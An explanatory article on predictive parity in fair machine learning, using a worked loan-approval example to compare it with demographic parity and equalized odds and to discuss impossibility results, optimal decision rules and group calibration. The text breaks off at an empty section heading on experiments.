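# Predictive parity in fair machine learning: why it is studied less than demographic parity and equalized odds, and whether calibrating each group is enough

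## Predictive parity and the criteria it is compared with

Fair machine learning is the part of computer science and statistics that studies whether predictive models treat groups of people fairly when their output guides decisions about loans, jobs, medical care or bail. Much of the field works with group criteria, which require some rate to be equal across groups, such as men and women. Predictive parity is the group criterion that requires positive decisions to be right equally often in every group. If a bank lends to two groups, for example, the same share of borrowers must repay in each.

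Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, trace predictive parity to Einhorn and Bass's 1971 work on employment testing. Researchers have studied it less than its two main alternatives, demographic parity and equalized odds. One explanation is that predictive parity already looks solved, since a lender can give its model the group attribute (the variable recording who belongs to which group) or correct each group's scores separately. Judging that explanation requires exact definitions, because several different properties are called predictive parity.

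### A lender and two groups

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups. A model gives every applicant a score S between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the person would repay. The bank approves everyone whose score reaches a cut-off. Write D = 1 for approval, Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, and A for the group. With invented figures, the result might be this confusion table, which sorts people by decision and outcome:

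| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positives) | 300 | 120 |
| Approved, would default (false positives) | 75 | 30 |
| Refused, would repay (false negatives) | 200 | 80 |
| Refused, would default (true negatives) | 425 | 770 |

Every rate in the debate comes from these eight numbers.

| Rate | Calculation | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | repayers ÷ all applicants | 50% | 20% |
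| Approval rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 37.5% | 15% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 15% | 3.75% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | approved repayers ÷ all approved | 80% | 80% |
| False omission rate (FOR) | refused repayers ÷ all refused | 32% | 9.4% |

The true and false positive rates group people by what they would do and measure how the bank treats them, whereas PPV and FOR group people by the bank's decision and measure what they then do. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) calls this the essential difference between the two kinds of criterion.

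A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. As Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) point out in *Fairness Metrics*, PPV is therefore easy to observe, while the true positive rate is not. FOR is not easy to observe either, because it concerns only people the bank turned away.

Here, "positive" means repayment, the outcome the bank wants. In models that predict default, the positive class is often default instead, which swaps false positives and false negatives. Barocas and colleagues call this a frequent source of confusion.

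### The three criteria

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(D = 1 | A = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 2)

The bank fails demographic parity because it approves 37.5% of one group and 15% of the other. The criterion ignores repayment, so even a perfect predictor violates it when base rates differ. A company can also satisfy it in bad faith. Barocas and colleagues imagine one that hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The people hired carelessly do worse on the job and leave their group with a poor record. This company would fail predictive parity, because a smaller share of its hires from that group do well.

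Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = 2)

Here the bank meets the first condition and fails the second. Researchers call the first condition on its own "equal opportunity". The usual argument for equalized odds is that it shows which group the model's mistakes harm.

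Predictive parity requires equal PPV:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 2)

The bank passes, since 80% of approved applicants repay in both groups.

### One name for two requirements

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses this last definition for a score cut at a stated threshold. Garg and colleagues and Baumann and colleagues adopt it, and so do Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*. But Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, require both equal PPV and equal FOR, and note in a footnote that other authors mean PPV alone. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, call this double requirement conditional use accuracy equality, and the legal scholar Sandra Mayson calls it overall predictive parity. Here, "predictive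 parity" without qualification means equal PPV alone.

The gap between the two meanings is large. The bank satisfies the narrow version and fails the broad one, because 32% of the people it refuses in group 1 would have repaid, against 9.4% in group 2. Nor could it simply raise group 2's figure to 32%. In any group the base rate is an average of PPV and FOR, weighted by the shares approved and refused:

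p = (approval rate × PPV) + (refusal rate × FOR)

So each group's base rate must lie between its FOR and its PPV, and a FOR common to both groups has to be below group 2's base rate of 20%. Suppose the bank aims for a PPV of 80% and a FOR of 10% in each group. It would then have to approve 57% of group 1 and 14% of group 2. It would also have to approve 91% of the repayers in group 1, up from 60% now, and its present scores may not be good enough for that.

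### Properties of decisions and properties of scores

Predictive parity describes yes-or-no decisions. Two related properties, sufficiency and group calibration, usually describe scores.

Sufficiency means that once the score is known, group membership carries no further information about the outcome. For every score s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 2)

Group calibration adds that the number must mean what it appears to mean. Of the people in each group who score s, a share s must have the outcome:

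P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every group a

An example from Garg and colleagues shows that sufficiency can hold without group calibration. A model gives loan applicants a score of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The upper two scores are accurate in both groups, but 40% of the people who score 0.25 would repay, again in both groups. The model satisfies sufficiency because each score corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups, but it is not calibrated within each group because the score of 0.25 does not match the 40% repayment rate. Relabelling 0.25 as 0.4 fixes this. Barocas and colleagues prove that a relabelling of this kind always exists, and so treat the two properties as essentially equivalent.

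Sufficiency can also apply to the decision itself, if approval and refusal are treated as a score with two values. It then means equal PPV and equal FOR across groups, which is the broad version of predictive parity. This is probably how the terms became confused. These criteria are nearly the same for a two-valued score but differ for a finer one, and thresholding a group-calibrated score does not generally produce equal PPV.

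Recent papers still mix these terms. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists a single criterion as "Sufficiency (Predictive Rate Parity / Calibration)". Benger and Ligett give the three names as synonyms in their introduction, then define each one separately. Chouldechova uses "calibration" to mean sufficiency, which requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups but doesn't require the number to be accurate. Baumann and colleagues describe an apparent contradiction in the literature. Some researchers wrote that ordinary training without a fairness constraint produces calibration and sufficiency, while Chouldechova wrote that a calibrated score can violate predictive parity. Both statements can be true, because the first is about scores and the second is about decisions.

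### Chouldechova's identity

The false positive rate, PPV, true positive rate and base rate of a group are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The repayers number pN, and the bank approves a share TPR of them:

true positives = TPR × p × N

The defaulters number (1 − p)N, and the bank approves a share FPR of them:

false positives = FPR × (1 − p) × N

PPV is the share of approvals that are true positives, so the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the second line by the first and setting the result equal to this ratio gives

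[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and therefore

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova writes the last factor equivalently as one minus the false negative rate. The derivation assumes nothing about the model, so the identity holds for any rule that sorts people into yes and no, including a loan officer's intuitive judgment.

Now put in the bank's figures. PPV is 0.8 in both groups, so the middle factor is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and TPR is 0.6 in both. Only the first factor differs:

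- Group 1: (0.5/0.5) × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, or 15%
- Group 2: (0.2/0.8) × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.0375, or 3.75%

A person who would default is four times as likely to get a loan in group 1 as in group 2, even though in both groups the bank approves the same share of repayers and a fifth of its approvals go to defaulters. As the confusion table shows, group 1 has more repayers and therefore more approvals, so it has 75 bad loans among only 500 defaulters, compared with 30 among 800 in group 2. A false positive arguably benefits a borrower, but it harms a defendant who is wrongly labelled high-risk, which is why the same arithmetic became central to the dispute over COMPAS, a score used in American courts.

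Groups can have different false positive rates even when their positive predictive values (PPVs) are only roughly equal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score used on two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a cut-off of 0.5, the PPVs are about 73% and 69%, but the false positive rates are about 27% and 9%.

### What can and cannot hold together

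It follows directly that if PPV is equal in two groups and their base rates differ, the groups cannot also have equal true and false positive rates. This is Chouldechova's impossibility result. Authors usually give perfect prediction as the exception, but equal PPV alone allows others. A bank that never approves a defaulter has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, and its true positive rates can be equal even if it rejects many repayers. If FOR must also be equal, perfect prediction is the only exception.

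Berk and colleagues show the conflict in a hypothetical parole example where equalized odds holds exactly and predictive parity fails only because the base rates differ. Half of the women fail on parole, and the algorithm's false positive and false negative rates for them are both 40%. For men, they double the number who fail but keep the number who succeed and both error rates the same. Predictions of failure are then wrong 25% of the time for men and 40% for women, while predictions of success are wrong 57% of the time for men and 40% for women.

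Equal PPV and equal TPR can hold together at different base rates, as Garg and colleagues note and the bank's table shows, but the false positive rates must then differ. Equal PPV and equal FPR can also hold together, but this can require a much lower true positive rate in one group. To bring group 1's false positive rate down to 3.75% with PPV still at 80%, the bank would have to cut that group's true positive rate from 60% to 15%. Chouldechova found the same kind of tradeoff in data on defendants from Broward County, Florida. Matching the false positive rate of Black defendants to that of white defendants at equal PPV would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

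Predictive parity and demographic parity can also hold together when base rates differ, provided the true positive rates are inversely proportional to the base rates. If the bank approved 15% of each group and 80% of those approved in each group repaid, it would satisfy both criteria, but it would approve 60% of the repayers in group 2 and only 24% in group 1. This is no longer possible if FOR must be equal too, because equal approval rates, PPV and FOR would make the weighted average given earlier, and so the base rate, the same in both groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits Barocas and colleagues with showing that demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible in every pairing. That claim concerns sufficiency and does not extend to equal PPV alone.

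Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a parallel result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They showed that three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome receive the same average score across groups, and so do people who do not have it.

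Their argument is short enough to run on the bank. If the scores are group-calibrated, they add up, within each group, to the number of repayers. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of repayers, the same in both groups as the second and third conditions demand. Then

- Group 1: 500x + 500y = 500
- Group 2: 800x + 200y = 200

The first equation gives y = 1 − x. Substituting this into the second gives 600x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. This means every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would describe the same line and have many solutions.

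The theorem also covers models that know which group a person belongs to, so using the group attribute offers no way round it.

The impossibility result depends on all three conditions applying to the same scores. A blog post, *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, gives a case where group-calibrated scores accompany decisions with equal error rates. Each group has 50 people, and the outcome occurs for 40 in the first group and 10 in the second. The classifier selects all of these people plus a fifth of the rest, so both groups have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 20%, which satisfies equalized odds. PPV is 40/42 (95%) in the first group and 10/18 (56%) in the second, so predictive parity fails badly. The scores are nevertheless calibrated in each group if each selected person's score is their group's PPV and everyone else's is 0.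 The post adds that this will rarely be possible with real models, because the same pair of error rates has to be attainable in both groups.

The impossibility results matter less in practice the more inequality between groups one will accept. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which the data must come ever closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction as the permitted violations of the three conditions shrink towards zero. If moderate violations are permitted, the data need not be so close to either. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that Bell and colleagues found many models on 18 real datasets that came close to satisfying the conflicting criteria once small disparities were allowed. The size of the disparities depends a good deal on the gap in base rates. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 15% in both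 groups. With the bank's base rates of 50% and 20%, the PPVs are 80% and 50%. With base rates of 51% and 39%, the reoffending rates of Black and white defendants in Chouldechova's data, they are 81% and 72%.

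## How uneven the research is, and the view that the mathematics explains it

The main fairness criteria generally conflict when base rates differ between groups, so developers of fair classifiers usually have to pick one. Zeng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers had mostly picked demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds, and that predictive parity and related criteria were "much less studied". They suggested this might be because a requirement about people who receive the same prediction is a complicated mathematical constraint.

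Other authors see no such gap. Benger and Ligett write that sufficiency has received significant attention. In *Towards Fair Predictions*, Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) describe independence (the family of demographic parity), separation (the family of equalized odds) and sufficiency as widely studied. In *Beyond Impossibility*, Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022) say much the same about the tension between sufficiency and separation. Most of these remarks come from the openings of research papers, where authors have reasons to call their subject neglected or important, so counts are better evidence.

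### What researchers measure and enforce

The most useful count is in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of 341 publications on methods for reducing bias. Of these, 324 ran experiments, and the survey records which metrics they used to measure bias. The most common were:

| Metric | Publications | Share of the 324 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, as a difference | 136 | 42% |
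| Equal opportunity (equal TPR) | 91 | 28% |
| Demographic parity, as a ratio | 60 | 19% |
| Equalized odds | 51 | 16% |
| Equal false positive rates | 38 | 12% |
| Equal accuracy | 29 | 9% |

The survey's table of popular metrics includes none based on predictive value. The survey gives the formula for PPV and mentions comparing groups on precision, which is another name for PPV, but doesn't report how many publications did so. The number is presumably below 29. The survey also describes calibration without giving a count. The average publication used two metrics and 45% used only one, so a criterion that isn't researchers' first choice often goes unmeasured.

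The same imbalance appears in software. The survey found three packages that implement methods for reducing bias, including Fairlearn. Fairlearn's user guide *Common fairness metrics* covers demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity, but not predictive parity. It adds that users can impose metrics like demographic parity as constraints while training a model. A Fairlearn user can still compute PPV for each group with one division, but someone learning the subject from this guide would not come across predictive parity.

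These counts probably understate interest in predictive parity, because it goes by several names. Police researchers compare "hit rates" and advertisers compare click-through rates, and Baumann and colleagues identify both with PPV. *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024) gives "outcome test" as another name. A survey of bias mitigation would miss much of this work.

It would also miss most of the work on calibration, which has a large literature of its own. Some of that work predates fair machine learning. *Classification* describes a criterion that the psychologist T. Anne Cleary proposed in the 1960s for educational tests: knowing a person's group should not help a linear model predict the outcome from the test score. Sufficiency implies this criterion, which the textbook calls the first and most influential fairness criterion in the testing literature. More recent research includes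 multicalibration, which extends calibration to a very large number of overlapping groups, and standard methods for recalibrating scores.

The conflicting remarks are easier to reconcile if we separate scores from decisions. Researchers have worked extensively on calibrated scores and regularly discuss sufficiency as one of the three main criteria. Far fewer have asked how to make yes-or-no decisions with equal predictive value across groups. Baumann and colleagues cite more than a dozen works that treat sufficiency or one of its halves as a main fairness metric, and report that no one who studied it had derived the best decision rule that satisfies it.

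The gap also appears where decisions have more than two possible outcomes, as when a lender sorts applicants into several credit tiers. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, found earlier multi-class versions of demographic parity and equalized odds. For sufficiency they knew only of work on binary outcomes, so they proposed a multi-class version of predictive parity. The gap was not unique to predictive parity, since they also had to supply multi-class versions of equal accuracy and of conditional demographic parity, which compares approval rates among people who are alike in some legitimate respect.

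### When the optimal rules arrived

The dates of research on each criterion are clearest in the theory of optimal decisions. An optimal fair rule makes the fewest errors, or earns the most, of all the rules that satisfy a given criterion. Decision-makers can use it to work out the least accuracy or profit they must give up to satisfy the criterion, and designers of practical methods can use it as a target.

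Hardt, Price and Srebro derived such a rule for equalized odds in 2016, showing that the best classifier that satisfies the criterion can be found by adjusting an ideal score. In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed that the best rule under either demographic parity or equal false positive rates applies a separate cut-off to each group, but they did not work out where the cut-offs lie. According to *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024), others characterised the rules for demographic parity and equal opportunity in 2018, and explicit formulas came in 2019 and 2021.

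Predictive parity had no comparable result until 2022, when Baumann and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues each published one. Baumann and colleagues called the gap surprising. Their paper also covers the case where both PPV and FOR must be equal across groups, but it assumes that scores vary continuously. Benger and Ligett supplied an exact solution for scores with a finite number of values only in 2026.

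The delay was therefore about six years for the first optimal rule, but other kinds of methods came sooner. Benger and Ligett cite two from 2019. Canetti and colleagues achieve sufficiency by letting the algorithm decline to decide some cases, and Celis and colleagues use an approximate objective.

The 2024 paper by Zeng and colleagues compares eight earlier theoretical works on optimal fair classifiers. Seven cover demographic parity, four cover equal opportunity, two cover equalized odds, and one covers equal false positive rates. The comparison does not include predictive parity. This omission is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because the paper's method applies only to criteria of a certain mathematical form, which predictive parity lacks.

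### Why a ratio is harder to handle

The form in question is linearity. Let pᵢ be the probability that applicant i would repay, and dᵢ the probability that the bank's rule approves this applicant. For an ordinary rule dᵢ is 0 or 1, and for a rule that uses a lottery it can lie in between. In a group of N applicants, of whom R would repay,

approval rate = Σ dᵢ / N

TPR = Σ pᵢdᵢ / R

FPR = Σ (1 − pᵢ)dᵢ / (N − R)

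PPV = Σ pᵢdᵢ / Σ dᵢ

In the first three formulas, the denominator depends only on the applicants, not on the rule. Each rate is therefore a weighted sum of the dᵢ with fixed weights, and setting it equal across two groups gives a linear equation. The denominator of PPV is the number of people approved, which depends on the rule, so approving one more applicant changes both the numerator and the denominator.

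Linearity matters because accuracy is linear too. Approving an applicant is correct with probability pᵢ and refusing is correct with probability 1 − pᵢ, so approving rather than refusing changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2pᵢ − 1. Finding the most accurate rule that satisfies demographic parity then means maximising one weighted sum while holding another at zero. Statisticians have known how to do this since 1933, when Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the same kind of problem to find the test that detects the most true effects at a given rate of false alarms.

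Their lemma, in the version that the 2024 paper uses, compares what each person adds to accuracy with what that person adds to the disparity between groups. If wᵢ is the second quantity, the best rule approves applicant i when

2pᵢ − 1 > t × wᵢ

for some number t. Take demographic parity with two groups of equal size. Here wᵢ is +2 for everyone in one group and −2 for everyone in the other, so the rule approves people in the first group when pᵢ > ½ + t and people in the second when pᵢ > ½ − t. One group's cut-off rises and the other's falls by the same amount. Only t remains to be found, and the search is easy because the disparity never increases as t grows. The same argument covers equal opportunity and equal false positive rates with different weights, and an extension of it covers equalized odds.

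None of this carries over directly to PPV. The trouble shows up when a lender mixes two rules. If one rule approves 10% of each group and another approves 30% of each group, tossing a coin for every applicant to decide which rule applies will approve 20% of each group, and demographic parity survives. Now take two rules that each satisfy predictive parity, one with a PPV of 90% and the other with a PPV of 60%:

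| | Group 1: approved | Would repay | PPV | Group 2: approved | Would repay | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% rule | 10 | 9 | 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 60% rule | 50 | 30 | 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Coin toss, on average | 30 | 19.5 | 65% | 30 | 25.5 | 85% |

Each rule has the same PPV in both groups, but the mixture has a PPV of 65% in group 1 and 85% in group 2. The averages differ because most of group 1's approvals come from the 60% rule, while most of group 2's come from the 90% rule. The set of rules that satisfy predictive parity is therefore not convex, meaning that a mixture of two rules in the set can fall outside it. Many standard optimisation methods rely on convexity to guarantee that a solution is the best overall if no small change can improve it.

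Zeng and colleagues ran into both problems in 2022. The Neyman–Pearson argument no longer applied, so they needed a proof by cases, which they call "quite involved". They also expected that the common approach of adding an unfairness penalty during training could settle on a poor solution, because PPV disparity is highly non-convex in the model's parameters.

Another technical advantage of demographic parity is that processing the data before training can guarantee it. If the processed data carry no information about group membership, no model trained on them can recover any, so every decision based on the model will satisfy demographic parity. Sufficiency offers no such guarantee, because a score can satisfy it while decisions based on that score do not. In the 2022 survey, 114 publications propose a method that works on the data before training, but the survey does not break these down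 by criterion, so it is unclear how many were motivated by this property.

In *Classification*, Barocas and colleagues give a moral reason for the popularity of independence, which is that all groups may have an equal claim to be accepted. They also give a "more mundane reason", which is that independence has convenient technical properties and is often the easiest criterion to work with. Their discussion of how to satisfy the criteria concentrates on independence. Grazioso and colleagues likewise say that group criteria dominate other approaches to fairness partly because they are computationally tractable.

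A small initial advantage could also have grown. The 2022 survey found 18 methods that had each been used as a benchmark in at least eight other publications. Researchers with a new method for demographic parity can compare it with established methods on familiar datasets, using a metric that reviewers expect. Before 2022, researchers working on predictive parity had few methods to compare theirs with and no optimal rule to measure against. On this account, predictive parity could have fallen behind because it was less convenient to study than the alternatives, even if it was not very difficult.

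### Fixing the target

The difficulty shrinks considerably if one decides in advance what PPV to aim for. Call the target c. A group's PPV equals c when

Σ pᵢdᵢ = c × Σ dᵢ

which rearranges to

Σ (pᵢ − c)dᵢ = 0

The equation no longer has a denominator, and the weights pᵢ − c do not depend on the rule, so the condition is linear. Among approved applicants, the total amount by which some applicants' chances of repaying exceed the target must equal the total amount by which others' fall short. Approving nobody also satisfies the equation, so one has to require at least one approval in each group. If two rules meet the same target, choosing between them by coin toss also meets it. The mixture in the table fails only because its two rules have different targets.

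Baumann and colleagues use this approach, solving the problem for one target PPV, repeating it for a range of targets, and keeping the best result. Once the target is fixed, each group can be treated separately, and the target determines the average value of an approved loan. In their example, a repaid loan earns 7 and a default loses 3, so the average loan at a PPV of 80% earns 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 3 = 5. If the average loan is profitable, the lender should approve as many people in each group as the target allows.

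Suppose the bank from the previous section uses group-calibrated scores that take five values. In group 1, 250 applicants score 0.9, 125 score 0.6, 375 score 0.4 and 250 score 0.2. In group 2, the corresponding numbers are 100, 50, 100 and 200, and the remaining 550 applicants score 0. With a cut-off of 0.6, these scores reproduce the earlier confusion table.

Now let the target be 70%. In group 1, the applicants who score 0.9 are each 0.2 above the target, which gives a surplus of 250 × 0.2 = 50. Approving everyone who scores 0.6 uses 125 × 0.1 = 12.5 of it. The remaining 37.5 pays for 125 applicants who score 0.4, since each of them is 0.3 below the target, and the bank can choose these 125 by lottery. It approves 500 people in total, of whom 350 would repay. The same steps in group 2 give 200 approvals and 140 repayers. Repeating the calculation for other targets gives:

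| Target PPV | Approved, group 1 | Approved, group 2 | Average earnings per loan | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 250 | 100 | 6 | 2,100 |
| 80% | 375 | 150 | 5 | 2,625 |
| 70% | 500 | 200 | 4 | 2,800 |
| 60% | 750 | 275 | 3 | 3,075 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 367 | 2 | 2,733 |

The best of these targets is 60%. A finer search would use a hundred or a thousand targets instead of five, which a computer could do easily. With less contrived rules, such as those in the table, mixing can produce only a small gap in PPV. A coin toss between the 80% and 60% rows produces a PPV of 66.7% in group 1 and 67.1% in group 2, because moving from one row to the other increases approvals by a similar proportion in both groups.

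The algorithm that Zeng and colleagues published in 2022 instead tries one cut-off after another in the first group, finds the cut-offs in the other groups that give the same PPV, and keeps the combination with the lowest cost. This is also a search over a single number, like the search for t under demographic parity.

Fixing the target also helps when exact equality is too strict. If the bank accepts any PPV between 70% and 75%, each group must satisfy two linear inequalities, Σ (pᵢ − 0.70)dᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ (pᵢ − 0.75)dᵢ ≤ 0. The broad version of predictive parity also needs a target for FOR, so the search covers pairs of targets. This takes more work, and one group or the other will be unable to meet many of the pairs.

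Benger and Ligett also make the problem linear, but they fix the share of people approved instead of the PPV. The PPV's denominator is then constant, and finding the highest possible PPV becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is to fill a bag of limited size with the most valuable contents. They solve it with a method George Dantzig published in 1957.

### How much the difficulty explains

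The fixed-target method needs no mathematics that was unavailable in 2016, and the proof that Baumann and colleagues give for a single target takes only a few paragraphs. Predictive parity was therefore not too hard a problem, at least for adjusting decisions after a model has produced its scores. It is still plausible that the problem was inconvenient, because the proof techniques used in 2016 and 2017 extended easily to another linear criterion but needed an extra step to cover PPV.

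The other criteria are also awkward to train for, although difficulty is a better explanation here because one cannot always solve a separate training problem for every target. Zeng and colleagues (2024) note that fairness measures are often non-convex, and sometimes not even differentiable, in a model's parameters. Researchers working on demographic parity and equalized odds used approximations to handle this, and 184 publications in the 2022 survey propose methods that act during training. Researchers have also taken on difficult proofs. In the same paper, Zeng and colleagues describe their result for equalized odds as requiring "an intricate and lengthy argument".

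The survey's counts partly fit the mathematical explanation. Demographic parity is the simplest criterion and the most used, and equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, is used more than equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates. But these two conditions are equally simple, since swapping repayers and defaulters turns the formula for one into the formula for the other. If mathematical convenience decided what researchers used, the two should be about equally common. Yet 91 publications used equal opportunity and 38 used equal false positive rates, so something other than the mathematics made equal opportunity more attractive.

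The counts also cover measurement, which requires no optimisation. The difference in PPV between two groups is as easy to compute as the difference in true positive rates, and both need the same data in a benchmark where every outcome is recorded. The difficulty of enforcing predictive parity can explain missing measurements only indirectly, through the habit of testing a method on the criterion it was designed to satisfy. Since 45% of publications report a single metric, that habit may well explain many of the missing measurements.

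If difficulty had been the main obstacle, work on predictive parity should have picked up after 2022, and there are some signs that it did. *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* reweights training examples to bring a model closer to sufficiency, and Benger and Ligett have extended the theory. But the older preference persists. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) develops a general theory of the best trade-offs between usefulness and separation, and does not cover calibration. The 2022 survey is too early to show whether the balance has shifted.

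The mathematics explains the lack of a multi-class definition even less well. A natural version of predictive parity for credit tiers would require that, among the people a lender places in each tier, the share correctly placed there is the same for every group. Stating this requires no proof or optimisation, but in 2026 Grazioso and colleagues found no earlier version.

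## The view that calibrating each group already solves the problem

Mathematical difficulty may account for only part of the gap in research. Researchers may also have seen little need for new methods to enforce a criterion that already holds. *Classification* states that sufficiency "often comes for free" with standard machine learning, and that imposing it "may not be much of an intervention".

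Supporters of this view argue that the best score a lender could compute from an applicant's features and group is calibrated in every group, and that ordinary training produces scores close to it. If some miscalibration remains, on this view, the lender can remove it afterwards by correcting each group's scores separately.

### The best possible score

Suppose the bank knows each applicant's group and whether the applicant's income is high or low. Half of each group has a high income. At both income levels, the repayment rate is 30 percentage points higher in group 1, and the base rates are again 50% in group 1 and 20% in the other group.

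| | Applicants | Would repay | Score from income alone | Score from income and group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, high income | 500 | 325 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Group 1, low income | 500 | 175 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Group 2, high income | 500 | 175 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Group 2, low income | 500 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The score based on income alone is calibrated overall but not within either group. Of the people who score 0.50, 65% would repay in group 1 and 35% in group 2. The score that also uses group membership is calibrated within both groups. It assigns 0.35 to both low earners in group 1 and high earners in group 2, and 35% of each would repay.

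This is true in general. Let X be everything the bank knows about an applicant apart from the group A, and let the score f* = E[Y | X, A] be the average outcome among people with the same features in the same group. Since Y is 1 for a repayer and 0 for a defaulter, f* is the probability of repayment.

Now take everyone in one group whose score is s. They may have different jobs, incomes and debts, but by definition each combination of features among them has a repayment rate of exactly s. If every part of a pool repays at rate s, so does the whole pool. In symbols:

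E[Y | f\*, A] = E[ E[Y | X, A] | f\*, A ] = E[ f\* | f\*, A ] = f\*

The first step uses the tower property, which means averaging within fine categories and then across them gives the same result as averaging everyone at once. The final expression is the score itself, so group calibration holds, which implies sufficiency.

The proof does not require the features to be informative. A bank that knew only each applicant's group could give everyone in group 1 a score of 0.5 and everyone in group 2 a score of 0.2. These scores are group-calibrated but useless for choosing between members of the same group.

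The proof also covers any other group the bank could identify from the inputs, such as women over 40 with a mortgage, so a single score is calibrated for all these groups at once. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software that checks whether two photographs show the same person, aiming to calibrate its scores across groups without group labels.

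*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) considers six ways in which groups can differ. The best score satisfies sufficiency in all six if it uses the group attribute, but without the attribute sufficiency is guaranteed in only one, where people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group. If the features almost reveal a person's group, however, the best score without the attribute is almost identical to the best score with it.

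### How close ordinary training comes

No bank knows f\*. It fits a model to past loans by minimising a loss, which is a penalty that grows as predictions move away from outcomes. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that a score f whose loss is close to the lowest possible must also be close to group calibration:

max{cal(f), suf(f)} ≤ 4 × √[ (L(f) − L\*) / κ ]

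The terms are:

- **cal(f)**, the calibration gap, is E| f − E[Y | f, A] |. For each applicant, take the distance between the score and the true repayment rate among members of the same group with that score, then average over all applicants.
- **suf(f)**, the sufficiency gap, is E| E[Y | f] − E[Y | f, A] |. It compares the repayment rate of everyone with a given score to the rate among members of one group with that score.
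- **L(f)** is the expected loss on new applicants. With squared loss, the penalty for one applicant is (f − Y)².
- **L\*** is the expected loss of f\*. It is usually above zero, because even the best score cannot foresee every default. The difference L(f) − L\* is called the excess risk.
- **κ** measures how sharply the loss punishes errors. It is 1 for squared loss and about 2.9 for logistic loss, the other common choice, if that loss is measured in bits.

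The reasoning is simplest for squared loss, where the excess risk is the average squared difference between f and f\*. At any score, a group's true repayment rate is the average of f\* among its members with that score. The calibration error there is therefore the average of f − f\*, in which positive and negative errors can cancel. So the calibration gap is at most the average of |f − f\*|, which is at most the square root of the excess risk.

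In the income example, the score that ignores the group differs from f\* by 0.15 for every applicant. The excess risk is therefore 0.15² = 0.0225, and its square root, 0.15, equals the calibration gap. The theorem's upper bound is four times that, or 0.6. Liu and colleagues need the factor of 4 only for the sufficiency gap, and even there a factor of 2 would be enough, because the sufficiency gap is never more than twice the calibration gap.

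The square root weakens the guarantee, since halving the limit requires cutting the excess risk to a quarter. Liu and colleagues prove that no better general rate is possible. Their limit is also looser for small groups.

For squared loss they split the excess risk into three parts, which correspond to the conditions under which ordinary training should work:

| Part of the excess risk | Condition that keeps it small |
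|---|---|
| Loss of the trained model above that of the best model of its type | Enough training data |
| Loss of that best model above that of the best score using X alone | A model class rich enough to express the real pattern |
| Average variation in f\* between groups, among people with the same X | Features from which the group attribute can be approximately predicted |

The last part is zero if the bank includes the group attribute among the features, or if the group makes no difference to repayment once X is known. In the income example it accounts for the whole 0.0225, so neither more data nor a more flexible model would help a bank that knew only income.

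### Experiments on income and reoffending

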